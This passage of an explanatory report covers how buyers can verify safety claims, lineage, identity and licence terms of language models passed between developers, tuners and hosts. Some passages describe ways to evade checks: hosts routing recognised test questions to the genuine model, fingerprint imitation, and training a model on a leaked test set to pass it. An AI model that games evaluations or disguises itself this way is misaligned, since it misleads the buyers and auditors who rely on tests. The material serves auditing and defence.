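A safety claim should contain enough detail for another company to repeat the test and to notice when the claim has lapsed. For the finished boiler assistant, the builder might sign something like this:

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | The hash of the 4-bit file, with the conversion method |
| Settings | Version 12 of the builder's instructions; search tool and filter switched on; temperature 0 |
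| Test set | 300 requests about dangerous gas work, drawn at random from householders' real questions and kept out of the training data |
| Scoring | Two registered gas engineers read every reply and check every tool call |
| Tester and date | The builder, 1 December 2026 |
| Result | No dangerous answers in 300; failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence |
| Harmless requests | The assistant wrongly refused 6 of 200 |
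| When it lapses | Any change to the model, settings or intended users |

How a safety test was scored matters as much as which model was tested. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave one AI judge 12 differently worded sets of instructions. The measured rate of harmful replies from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and much of that variation came from rewording instructions without changing their meaning.

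Temperature controls how much randomness goes into each reply. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that asking each question only once put 7.6% of prompts in the wrong category, and it recommends at least ten attempts per prompt. Prompts that ever produced a harmful answer typically took two attempts to do so, and a user may well ask twice.

The 1% figure in the claim comes from a short calculation. If the assistant fails on a fraction p of questions, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent tests is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

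p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or just under 1%.

If the true failure rate were above the bound, a test run with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. The developer's original score of 3 failures in 100 requests looks weaker under the same method, which allows a true failure rate of up to 7.6%.

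A bound of 1% may still be too high. If householders ask the assistant 20,000 such questions a year, it would allow up to 200 dangerous answers. The bound holds only if the scorers catch every failure. If they missed half, it would double to 2%. The tests must also be independent, so 300 rewordings of one question about a gas valve don't count as 300 tests. The questions are a random sample of what ordinary customers ask, so the bound doesn't apply to someone deliberately searching for a prompt that gets a dangerous answer.

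To compare a model before and after a change, the tester should put the same questions to both versions and count only those where the verdicts differ. A few changed verdicts don't prove that the change did harm. Kaya found that even 8-bit compression, which left the overall rate of harmful replies about the same, changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts. Suppose refusals fall from 97 to 94 because the new version answers four requests that the old one refused, and refuses one that the old one answered. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur 37.5% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the model became less safe. If refusals fall from 97 to 81, with 18 changes for the worse and 2 for the better, the chance is about 1 in 2,500.

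The developer can make retesting easier by supplying the test questions, the scoring instructions and the original model's replies. But it should hold back some of the questions, because a fine-tuner that has the full set can train its model to pass.

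## Whether the next company can check what it received

A signed test result helps the boiler maker only if it applies to the model the assistant actually uses. The tuning service might have started from a cheaper model than the one on its invoice, or the host might be running a different file from the one the builder tested. A buyer therefore needs to check that a model descends from the one its seller names, and that the host is running the model it sells.

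### Finding a model's parent

A hash can't show which model another was derived from, because fine-tuning and quantization both change the hash, so public repositories mostly rely on what the uploader reports. Hugging Face has an optional field for the parent model, but nobody verifies the entries. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a survey in which over 60% of the site's models had no documented parent.

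The weights usually give the parent away. Fine-tuning adjusts most weights only slightly, so a tuned model stays close to the model it started from. Two models that companies trained separately have almost nothing in common, even if they have the same shape. modelDNA, a free tool, uses this to identify parents. It reads weights from the same positions in both models, treats them as two long lists of numbers, a and b, and calculates the cosine between them:

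cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The result is close to 1 for near-copies and close to 0 for unrelated models. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

The tool combines this cosine with three other signals. One of them, based on the singular values of the weight matrices, still works even if someone shuffles or rotates the weights to disguise them. Because the tool only samples the weights, it downloads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model and finishes in about two minutes on a laptop.

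Bin Adil and Aamir tested it on 13 public models whose parents the companies had documented. It identified the right parent from eight candidates every time and made no false matches in 107 pairings of unrelated models. By the calculation used for the gas test, no errors in 107 trials still allows a false-match rate of up to 2.8%, and these pairings weren't independent, because the same models appeared in many of them. Hugging Face has 2.9 million models, so even a 1% rate could lead to false accusations against tens of thousands of uploaders.

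Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a missed match. Their tool names a parent model only if it estimates the probability at 90% or more, and it reports anything from 50% to 90% as unresolved. It also shows how similar unrelated models normally are. That context was missing in 2025, when anonymous analysts reported a correlation of 0.927 between parts of a Huawei model and an Alibaba one. Huawei denied copying, and people argued about the number for days before they saw it compared with the 0.3 to 0.7 typical of unrelated models.

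The builder of the boiler assistant could use such a tool to check that the tuning service started from version 2. The tool would be less useful for checking the host, because compressing the weights to 4 bits changes them about as much as light fine-tuning does. The results may not show whether the host compressed the tuned model or, by mistake, the original.

Other gaps are harder to close. If a company trains a new model on another model's answers (distillation), the new weights contain no trace of the old ones. The tool's database covers only 37 base models, and the tool found no match for a model whose maker had added layers. Someone who retrained a stolen model extensively could probably escape detection too.

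Merged models have several parents, and a fingerprint can sometimes recover the recipe. If y is the merged model's sample, x₀ the sample from the shared base model, and xᵢ the sample from parent i, then

y − x₀ ≈ Σ βᵢ(xᵢ − x₀),

where βᵢ is the share that parent i contributed. For a merge of three models with published shares of 36%, 34% and 30%, the tool recovered each share to within about one percentage point. A buyer could use this to find out whether one ingredient was a model with its refusals removed. But the buyer has to supply a list of suspects, and a wrong list gives misleading shares.

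### Which model came first

The cosine similarity between two models is the same in either order, so it can't show which model was derived from the other. That direction matters in a dispute over who copied whom. It also matters when somebody finds a backdoor, because a model can pass a backdoor to models derived from it but not to the model it came from.

In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) work out which of two related models is the parent by comparing both with a third model from the same family. If two companies fine-tune the same parent on different data, the weight changes from the parent to each child point in nearly unrelated directions. But the changes from one child to the parent and from that child to the other child point partly the same way, because both include undoing the first child's training. The model whose two sets of changes overlap less is therefore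 probably the parent.

Let ρ be the cosine between the two children's weight changes, and λ the size of the first child's change divided by the size of the second's. Then

overlap seen from the parent = ρ

overlap seen from the first child = (λ − ρ) / √(λ² + 1 − 2λρ).

If the two changes are equal in size and at right angles, the overlap is 0 when measured from the parent and about 0.71 when measured from the child. The method gives the right answer whenever ρ, the overlap measured from the parent, is less than λ/2, where λ is the size of the child's change divided by the size of the other child's. It is therefore least reliable for a lightly tuned model. If training on the boiler manuals moved the weights a tenth as far as the other child's training did, ρ would have to be below 0.05 for the method to work.

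The method put 95.3% of parent-child pairs in the right order across 176 language models in 16 families. Li and colleagues checked its results against what uploaders had declared on Hugging Face, so a few of the apparent errors might be mistakes in those declarations. An auditor using the method needs the models' weights and must already know that the models are related.

A builder that can reach its tuned model only through a host has no weights to compare. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) infers a model's parent from the probabilities that models assign to text. Fine-tuning raises the probability that a model assigns to its training text, and the model's descendants inherit some of that increase. On 25 small family trees, the method identified the right parent 74% of the time when the researchers used the actual training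 examples, compared with at most 17% for guessing. The researchers also knew every model and training task in each tree, which an outside buyer often wouldn't.

The builder has its own manuals, so it could run passages from them through both version 2 and the tuned model, and check that the tuned model assigns them a higher probability than version 2 does. That would be decent evidence that the tuning service used the manuals, but it wouldn't rule out that the service also secretly added posts from a repair forum.

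### The Kimi Vendor Verifier

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, publishes the weights of its Kimi models and also sells access to them. After Kimi K2's release, users complained that it was unreliable at calling tools, such as a search engine or a booking system. Moonshot found large differences between hosts, and its *K2 Vendor Verifier* explains that customers were choosing hosts by speed and price and could easily miss a loss of accuracy.

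The verifier sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's own service. It first checks whether the host's model calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's service. Precision, p, is the share of the host's tool calls that Moonshot's service also made, and recall, r, is the share of Moonshot's calls that the host also made. The similarity score is 2pr / (p + r). The verifier then checks what share of the host's calls were in a valid format.

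Models answer with some randomness, so even Moonshot's service scored only about 76% on similarity when Moonshot ran it repeatedly with K2 Thinking, a version of the model that reasons at length. Moonshot set the pass mark for that model at 73%, and at 80% for the older K2 0905. These are some of the results from 15 November 2025:

| Model | Service | Tool calls | Similarity | Valid format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
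| K2 Thinking | Moonshot | 1,958 | Reference | 100% |
| K2 Thinking | Fireworks | 1,703 | Pass | 100% |
| K2 Thinking | Together | 1,893 | Pass | 85% |
| K2 Thinking | Chutes | 3,657 | 68% (fail) | 83% |
| K2 0905 | Moonshot | 1,274 | Reference | 100% |
| K2 0905 | Together | 1,266 | Pass | 72% |
| K2 0905 | Groq | 1,042 | 70% (fail) | 100% |
| K2 0905 | Nebius | 644 | 51% (fail) | 84% |

Groq's tool calls were all in a valid format, but too many came at the wrong moments. Nebius called tools about half as often as Moonshot did, which would matter to a builder whose assistant has to look up the manual before answering.

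At least some of these differences had nothing to do with the weights. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* tells how an engineer ran K2 0905 on vLLM, a popular free program for serving models. The first attempt produced 218 valid tool calls, while Moonshot's service made 1,286. The engineer traced the failures to three faults:

- vLLM dropped a setting that adds a marker telling the model to begin its reply. Without the marker, the model often just carried on the user's text.
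- vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and K2's template, which arranges a conversation into a prompt, pasted the list's raw code into the prompt.
- K2 expects a particular style of label on earlier tool calls. When a conversation contained other labels, K2 sometimes copied them, and vLLM discarded the resulting calls.

Moonshot corrected the template, which fixed the first two faults and made the third less common. Valid calls rose to about 1,000 with no change to the weights. Before the correction, a host could have served the exact files Moonshot published, with every hash matching, and most tool calls would still have failed.

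About a quarter of the calls remained invalid. K2 sometimes called tools that weren't listed in the request. Moonshot's own service has an extra component that prevents this, but vLLM lacks it, so Moonshot was grading hosts partly on something it hadn't included in the download. Four hosts scored 72% or 73% on valid format for K2 0905, close to vLLM's 76%, so they may have been running standard software without that component.

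The verifier has since grown into a wider set of tests. In Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which introduced the Kimi Vendor Verifier with the K2.6 model, the company says that many of the odd scores users reported came from wrong sampling settings, such as temperature. It now enforces the right ones on its own service, but it still found widespread differences among other hosts. The new verifier has six parts:

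- a check that the host enforces the correct settings, which it must pass before the other tests
- a five-minute test of reading text in images
- a harder test with varied images
- long mathematics problems, which expose memory faults and compression damage that short tests miss
- the tool-call test
- a full programming test, which Moonshot hasn't published

One full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. A developer can manage that, but it is a lot for a small builder to repeat whenever its host updates the software. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so that they can fix problems before customers use them, which probably prevents more harm than finding the problems afterwards.

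Moonshot competes with the hosts it grades, so independent results are useful. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis compared 103 hosted services for six open-weight models with copies it ran itself (*Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1*, 2026). It found that 24 of the services were significantly less accurate. Chance alone would produce two or three such results if all 103 services were as accurate as the copies, so most of the 24 differences are probably real.

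Hosted models usually scored lower because of limits on reply length, too little reasoning, badly formatted tool calls or timeouts, and rarely because of compression. One host's 16,384-token limit cut GLM-5.3's score on hard science questions from 63.6% to 7.6%, because the model ran out of space before it could answer. Three hosts served GLM-5.3 Flash compressed to 4 bits, and all matched the 8-bit reference.

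But neither Moonshot nor Artificial Analysis measures refusals, so a host could pass both sets of tests even if compression had weakened the model's refusals. The builder still has to ask the host's live service the gas questions.

### Hosts that recognise the test

A dishonest host could send test questions it recognizes to the full model and all other requests to a cheaper one. Half of the requests in Moonshot's tool-call test are public. EvalScope's *k2 verifier*, a version of the test that anyone can run, uses those 2,000 requests. A host that kept its logs could collect the other half the first time Moonshot tested it.

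A buyer can check more reliably with private test questions. The builder could collect questions from real householders, keep them secret, and send a few each day through the same account as its customers' traffic, so the host would have no obvious way to pick them out. But this tests only whether the assistant answers well, and a cheaper model substituted by the host might answer most boiler questions well enough to escape notice.

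### Statistical tests from outside

Other tests look for traces of the model in its replies. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried using several of them to detect a host that secretly compresses a model. Classifiers trained to tell the original model's replies from those of an 8-bit version were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. In earlier work by others, similar classifiers had told entirely different models apart with about 98% accuracy.

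A statistical comparison of many replies did better on large models, but it failed when the host mixed replies from both versions. Comparing replies word for word didn't work either, because even with randomness switched off, the services the researchers tested never exactly matched their own copies across 100 prompts, probably because of hardware and software differences.

The probabilities a model assigns to each word are more revealing, and Cai and colleagues consider them the strongest software evidence. But a host can decline to provide them, and the buyer needs its own copy of the model to compare them against.

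*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, a newer method that extracts more information from text alone. IRIS asks a service for random digits or coin flips. Language models are bad at producing random output, and each has its own biases. IRIS learns the biases of the genuine model and then counts the replies that look unusual for it.

If the genuine model gives unusual replies at a rate a, the cheaper model at a rate q, and the service at a rate f, then the share of requests going to the cheaper model is about

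ε = (f − a) / (q − a).

For example, if a is 2%, q is 62% and the service's rate is 20%, the host is diverting about 30% of requests.

Zhang and colleagues simulated such hosts with real replies from 17 models. When a host sent 30% of requests to another model, IRIS detected the switch with 80 queries 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of honest cases. The 85% average excludes 54 of the 272 pairings, in which the models were too similar or the genuine model had no distinctive habits. Many of the excluded pairs were closely related, as a lightly tuned model and its parent would be, so IRIS might miss a host that served the builder the untuned version.

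IRIS also detects differences that may be innocent. When Zhang and colleagues compared hosts that sold the same open-weight model, it found a difference in 14 of 15 pairs, which they attribute to real variations in precision and software. A positive result therefore justifies asking the host what it is running, but is weak evidence of fraud.

Some resellers sell a different model from the one they advertise. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of unofficial resellers in which about 46% of services failed a fingerprint check. One claimed to sell access to GPT-5 but appeared to run GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model. Zhang and colleagues also cite evidence that a weaker model can be trained to imitate another model's fingerprint, so a seller determined to cheat might pass the check.

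### Hardware that reports what it runs

A host can offer better evidence by running the model in a trusted execution environment, a part of a chip that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The chip hashes the software it loads, and that software can hash the weights. The chip signs the hashes with a key that never leaves it. A buyer checks the signature with the chip maker's public key and can tell from the hashes whether the host swapped the builder's 4-bit file for another.

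The slowdown from this protection looks acceptable. Cai and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on an Nvidia H100 with and without it. The protection reduced the number of words the chip could generate per second by 15% when it handled one request at a time, but by less than 3% when it handled 64 at once, which is closer to how a busy host operates. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites a higher figure of about 20% for the same chip.

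The buyer has to trust the chip maker instead of the host, and researchers have broken some of these protections. The host must also own suitable chips and agree to use them. The chip's report only identifies the software. It would have identified the version of vLLM that broke K2's tool calls, but a buyer would still have had to know that this version was faulty.

### Proofs of the computation

A host can use cryptographic proofs to show which weights it ran, without relying on a chip maker. It first publishes a commitment to its weights, a short value that it can't later match to different weights. With each reply, it supplies a proof that those weights produced that reply from the given input. The buyer can check the proof without seeing the weights.

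In *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026), the host proves each layer's computation separately, which is possible because each layer of a language model needs only its own weights and the previous layer's output. A chain of hashes ensures that each layer's output is the next layer's input. The proofs for a 12-layer model total about 83 kilobytes. If the buyer checks every layer and the underlying cryptography holds, a forged set of proofs for a 32-layer model would have about a 3 in 10³⁷ chance of passing.

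The difficulty is speed. Wang projects that proving a single pass through GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, would take about 14 minutes on one GPU, or 2 minutes on 12. Wang proved complete layers only for much narrower models, and a 70-billion-parameter model is over 500 times larger than GPT-2 Small. Wang intends the method for audits and high-stakes decisions that can wait a few minutes, but a householder with a cold boiler won't wait that long for each answer.

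Guo and colleagues avoid most of the cost by proving only a random sample. An auditor sends requests that look like any customer's, and asks for proofs only after the replies arrive. The host therefore can't prepare honest answers for the audit alone. Suppose the host cheats on 10% of requests, and the check catches just 1% of the bad replies but never accuses an honest one. To catch the host with 95% probability, the auditor needs

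N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.10 × 0.01) ≈ 3,000 requests.

That number stays the same no matter how many customers the host serves, and the prototype slowed the service by only about 1%. Guo and colleagues assume that the host is cheating to save money, so it has to cheat often. A host that swapped models for only a few hours when demand was high might escape detection.

| | Outside test (IRIS) | Protected hardware | Cryptographic proof (NanoZK) |
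|---|---|---|---|
| What a pass shows | The replies resemble the named model's | The chip loaded this software and these weights | These weights produced this reply |
| Detection | 85% on average if the host diverts 30% of requests, excluding hard cases | Any change to the hashed files, unless somebody breaks the chip | Practically certain |
| Cost | 80 short requests | About 3% to 20% of capacity | Minutes per pass for a very small model (projected) |
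| What it requires | A trusted copy of the model to learn from | A willing host with suitable chips | A willing host and much faster proofs |

For the boiler assistant, protected hardware looks like the best choice if the host offers it. Otherwise, the builder can run a cheap outside test and investigate any odd results.

### A safety test that nobody can tamper with

Protected hardware can also vouch for a test score. A developer may not want to hand its weights to an outside tester, and the tester may want to keep its questions secret. In Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, the two sides never have to trust each other with either:

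1. The sealed environment starts up and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement showing which software is running.
2. The developer encrypts its weights so that only the sealed environment can read them. The tester does the same with its questions and scoring program.
3. The environment runs the test and releases a single score.
4. The chip signs a statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the questions and the scoring program. The statement goes into a public log.
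5. When a customer later uses the model in another sealed environment, each reply can come with a signed statement linking it to the model that earned the score.

Schnabl and colleagues at Cambridge tried this with a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon's servers. On a test of toxic replies, the model failed 2.4% of 500 prompts, close to the 2.6% for an uncompressed copy on an ordinary GPU. But it produced only about two tokens a second, because Amazon's sealed environment had no GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on an unprotected processor and $0.12 on a GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times the GPU cost seems to describe the unprotected processor. The researchers expect a version on protected GPUs to cost about five times as much as ordinary use, at best.

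The design has an optional first step in which the sealed environment compresses the model and signs a record linking the original and compressed files. This could solve the problem Liu and Tsai found with compressed models, since a buyer wouldn't need to repeat the conversion to know that the host's 4-bit file came from the tuned model. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest relying on the record to test the compressed model instead of the full one. That is risky because compression affects refusals unpredictably.

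The hardware also cannot check whether the questions were good. A test with no gas questions would still produce a valid signed score. The boiler maker would have to rely on the tester's judgement or ask to see a sample of the questions.

### What a buyer can check now

| Kind of claim | If the buyer has the weights | If the buyer has only a hosted service | What still rests on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
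| Identity | Compare hashes | Test from outside, or ask for a hardware report | Which file an ordinary host is running at any moment |
| Provenance | Look for a known parent | Check whether the model has learned the training text, if the host gives probabilities | What else went into the training |
| Safety | Repeat the test | Repeat the test on the live service | Scores from tests that the buyer can't see or repeat |
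| Permission | Identify the parent and read its licence | Read the terms the seller supplies | Whether the seller had the right to grant permission |

A buyer with the weights can check a lot, and some checks take only minutes. Builders could reasonably make those routine, as drug makers test the identity of ingredients on arrival. But the boiler maker has neither the weights nor an account with the host. It can test the finished assistant, which matters most for its customers' safety, and depends on the builder for nearly everything else. It could ask in its contract for the host's hardware reports and for the right to send its own questions to the host.

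Permission claims are the hardest to check technically, because the weights contain no record of what a licence allows. A fingerprint might show that a model came from a parent whose licence forbids dangerous uses. The buyer would then have to find out whether that restriction still applied after the model had passed through three other companies.

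## Whether limits on use reach the final product

Suppose the developer's licence forbids using the model to guide unqualified people through gas work. A boiler maker that knew this might have kept the assistant off its public website. But the boiler maker bought the assistant from its builder and never dealt with the developer. It will learn of the limit only if the builder repeats it in their contract, which lawyers call a flow-down. The builder may not have read the licence.

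### How limits travel

An open-weight developer can set limits on use in the licence for the weights. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) quotes Google's licence for its Gemma models, which banned sexually explicit uses, among other uses, and required anyone who passed on Gemma or a derivative to include a copy of the licence.

A closed developer can make its usage policy a condition of every account and require customers to impose it on their own users, so it doesn't depend on a document travelling with a file. It also sees the requests. But if a customer doesn't pass along identifiers for its end users, a developer such as OpenAI must either tolerate one person's misuse or cut off the whole business.

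The developer of an open-weight model may have no contract with the companies that host it or with their customers. Moonshot AI has started to change this with its Kimi licences. The July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 was the permissive MIT licence with one added clause. It requires a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2", even if the product uses only a derivative of the model. The July 2026 licence for Kimi K3 goes further. A company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it can use K3 commercially if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months (clause quoted in Willison, 2026). The blog Interconnected calls that threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

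The K3 clause is about money, but a developer that has a contract with every large host could also pass on use limits through those contracts. The table compares the three arrangements.

| | Gemma licence (open weights) | OpenAI's own service (closed) | Large host serving Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the next company accepts | A licence with a list of banned uses | OpenAI's policies | A separate agreement with Moonshot |
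| How the terms reach later companies | Each recipient must pass on a copy | The customer puts them in its own terms | The host puts them in its own terms, if the agreement requires it |
| Who can watch for misuse | Whoever runs the model | OpenAI | The host |
| Who can cut off access | A host can close an account, but nobody can disable a downloaded copy | OpenAI | The host can close an account, and Moonshot can refuse the host an agreement |

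An open-weight developer can do little to enforce its terms except sue, and it can sue only if it finds out about the misuse. Courts have treated the conditions of open-source licences as enforceable under copyright law, and in 2024 a French appeal court awarded substantial damages against the telecoms company Orange for breaching such conditions. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) mentions that case and also cites the legal scholars Henderson and Lemley, who argue that many restrictions in AI terms of use are legally fragile by comparison. Part of the difficulty is that a contract normally binds only those who agreed to it, so a boiler maker that never saw the developer's terms can say that it never accepted them.

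Unclear wording can also keep a builder from passing on a duty accurately, because the builder can't tell whether the duty applies. Soon after Moonshot published the K2 clause, Duan (2025) asked on the Open Source Initiative's mailing list, in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, whether the clause would cover someone who used Kimi only to clean a dataset and then trained a different model on the result. He also asked what counted as a derivative work, and how anyone would count monthly users when the licence lets people sublicense the model.

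### Licences that change along the way

Laufer and colleagues studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and compared licence labels across 320,065 parent-child pairs. In about 15% of the pairs, the derivative had a different licence from its parent.

The researchers ranked the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted the changes, and 84% of the changes went from a higher-ranked licence to a lower-ranked one. If the changes had been random, about half would have done so. The licences for Gemma and several Llama models ranked near the top, along with others that restrict uses, and most of those at the bottom had no such limits. Gemma's licence most often changed to Apache-2.0 or MIT, neither of which bans any use.

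A company that downloads one of these relabelled models has no reason to look for a list of banned uses. If each handover had a 15% chance of changing the label, the original label would remain after three handovers about 61% of the time (0.85³). The figure could be lower for restrictive licences, because the 15% average includes permissive licences, which people have less reason to change.

A changed label doesn't prove that anyone broke the licence. The uploader might have had permission, or might have picked the wrong entry from a menu. Laufer and colleagues suspect that market pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of enforcement. Their data can't distinguish this explanation from carelessness, and the model cards show signs of carelessness. A derivative's card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives have cards with a phrase such as "automatically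 generated". A program that fills in a template won't copy a list of banned uses unless somebody designed it to.

### Missing notices and broken limits

A company can also keep the right licence label on a model but leave out the licence text. Permissive licences such as MIT let people do almost anything with a model, provided they keep the licence text and copyright notice with it. To check whether people do this, Jewitt and colleagues traced 124,278 chains, each running from a dataset on Hugging Face, through a model, to an application on the code-sharing site GitHub.

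Of the 4,077 permissively labelled models in fully permissive chains, 95.8% lacked the full licence text. Only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the applications. Large organisations did no better, as only seven of 462 datasets and models from 15 of the most-followed verified organisations had both. Jewitt and colleagues attribute much of this to the design of GitHub and Hugging Face. GitHub users expect to find a licence file in every project, whereas Hugging Face asks for a licence label on the model card, and most uploaders provide only that.

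The few models with complete paperwork had 2,104 links to applications, and the application kept the model's copyright notice in only 121 of them (5.75%).

That last figure probably overstates the number of licence breaches. The researchers identified applications by finding code that loads a named model, but such code often fetches the model from Hugging Face when it runs. The application's publisher may therefore never give anyone a copy of the model, and may have no duty to supply the notice that goes with each copy. The search also counted a notice only if it appeared word for word. The finding about missing licence texts is more reliable, because those files should have been in the model's own repository. The search could miss a file in an unusual place, but in a check against full scans it found about 94% of what was there.

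Neither study measured how often people break use limits. Laufer and colleagues compared labels. Jewitt and colleagues audited only the MIT, Apache-2.0 and BSD-3-Clause licences, which contain no use limits, and left out licences such as the Responsible AI Licences, which ban uses like surveillance.

A notice can disappear without anyone breaking a limit. Suppose the tuning service relabels the boiler model as Apache-2.0, so the developer's ban on gas advice to unqualified people is lost. If the boiler maker happens to offer the assistant only to registered engineers, nobody violates the ban. But even if every company passes on the full licence, the boiler maker could still open the assistant to householders. To count broken limits, a researcher would have to find products built on restricted models and see what they do.

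### How many downloads carry a limit

Most downloads are of models with no documented use limit to pass on to the final product. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) examines the licences of 2,875 heavily downloaded Hugging Face models, which account for about half of all downloads. In 2025, up to August, 55.1% of the downloads analysed were of models under open-use licences. Another 31.2% were of models with no documented licence, up from 17.3% in 2022 and earlier. Only 9.7% were of models with an acceptable use policy.

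It is unclear whether licences with use policies account for a growing share of downloads. A chart caption in the paper describes them as the main replacement for open licences, but the table shows their share falling from 14.5% in 2023 to 9.7% in both 2024 and 2025. The growth in undocumented licences is clearer, and arguably worse for a careful buyer than use policies are, because the buyer can't obey a limit it has no way to find.

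Some developers make people accept conditions or share information before downloading a model. Such models accounted for about 3.6% of downloads in 2025. The requirement ensures that the first recipient clicks to accept the terms, but it doesn't ensure that someone who downloads a derivative from another person's page does the same.

A buyer could look for the terms by tracing the model back to its origin. In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people who publish models and 95 who build applications with them about tracing models. Only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the builders had traced a model past its immediate parent. The obstacles included undocumented base models, which 40.0% of publishers and 45.3% of builders mentioned, and information scattered across several sites.

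Legal compliance was a leading reason for tracing a model among both the publishers and the users surveyed, and 48.8% of publishers and 34.7% of users called the licence critical when choosing one. Yet only 14.0% of publishers and 23.2% of users named licence violations among their top three worries about reusing models. They may trust what the model's page says. Most publishers relied on that page to confirm which base model they were using, and only 24.0% of publishers and 14.7% of users inspected the weights or audited the model by hand. The survey is small, and only about one in 14 of the publishers invited and one in 19 of the users replied. People who answer a survey about documentation probably care about it more than most, so the true rates of tracing may be lower.

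### Cursor's Composer 2

In March 2026, the American company Anysphere launched Composer 2, a model for its AI coding tool, Cursor. According to VentureBeat, the company advertised "frontier-level coding intelligence" in its announcement without mentioning that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A developer found out within hours by routing Cursor's traffic through a program on his computer and reading the model's name in an outgoing request.

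Cursor then confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Moonshot's Kimi. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base, as eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* reports. He also said Cursor was following the licence. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called the omission "a miss", according to Dataconomy.

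K2.5's licence has the same display clause as K2's, with the name updated, according to a reader who quoted it in the discussion thread *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model*. VentureBeat put Cursor's value at $29.3 billion, so the company very probably earned more than $20 million a month, and the clause on its face would have required it to display "Kimi K2.5". But Moonshot publicly congratulated Cursor and said, in a statement that Willison reproduces, that Cursor used the model through Fireworks, a host that also ran the training, "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". That partnership may have replaced the public licence's terms. Cursor failed to tell its customers where the model came from, but the known facts don't establish that it broke the licence.

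All three companies that needed the permission terms apparently had them, but customers could not check this until Moonshot posted its statement. A signed permission claim from Moonshot, published with Composer 2, would have let them check on the first day, although it would also have revealed the base model, which Cursor had not named.

Composer 2 is also a rare example of a modification large enough to meet the EU's one-third threshold. If a quarter of the computing came from the base, Cursor's own training used three times as much as Kimi K2.5's, or nine times the threshold. In the EU, Cursor would probably count as the provider of a new model and have to document its changes. But most of that documentation would go to regulators and companies building on the model, so a programmer using Cursor might still not learn that Composer 2 is based on Kimi.

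Companies may have commercial reasons to keep quiet about a model's origin. In November 2026, the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published an investigation into the use of Chinese models by Anysphere (which makes Cursor), Airbnb and DoorDash. They warned that a model can be "adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" without anyone disclosing where it came from (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* that Cursor may now drop Chinese models because of the geopolitical risk.

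The committees were worried about Chinese influence, not use limits, but their findings also show how little control some developers have over how their models are used. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American providers' machines, and that one assistant built on them handles about 80,000 customer-support interactions a day. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one, so Alibaba would have no account to close if it objected to how Airbnb used Qwen.

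### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A limit can also reach the user unchanged, only for the user to refuse it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked the US Department of Defense for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported that month in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

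The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found a parallel designation under another law to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

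The majority's reasoning is awkward for anyone who wants developers to enforce limits on use. The developer of a closed model can enforce them because it keeps control of the model, but in this case the government successfully argued that such control made the supplier a risk. An ordinary company, such as a boiler maker, could have a milder version of this worry. It might reasonably fear that a developer would change the model or cut off the assistant in midwinter over a misunderstanding. It could avoid that by running an open-weight model on its own machines, but then nobody outside the company could stop a dangerous use.

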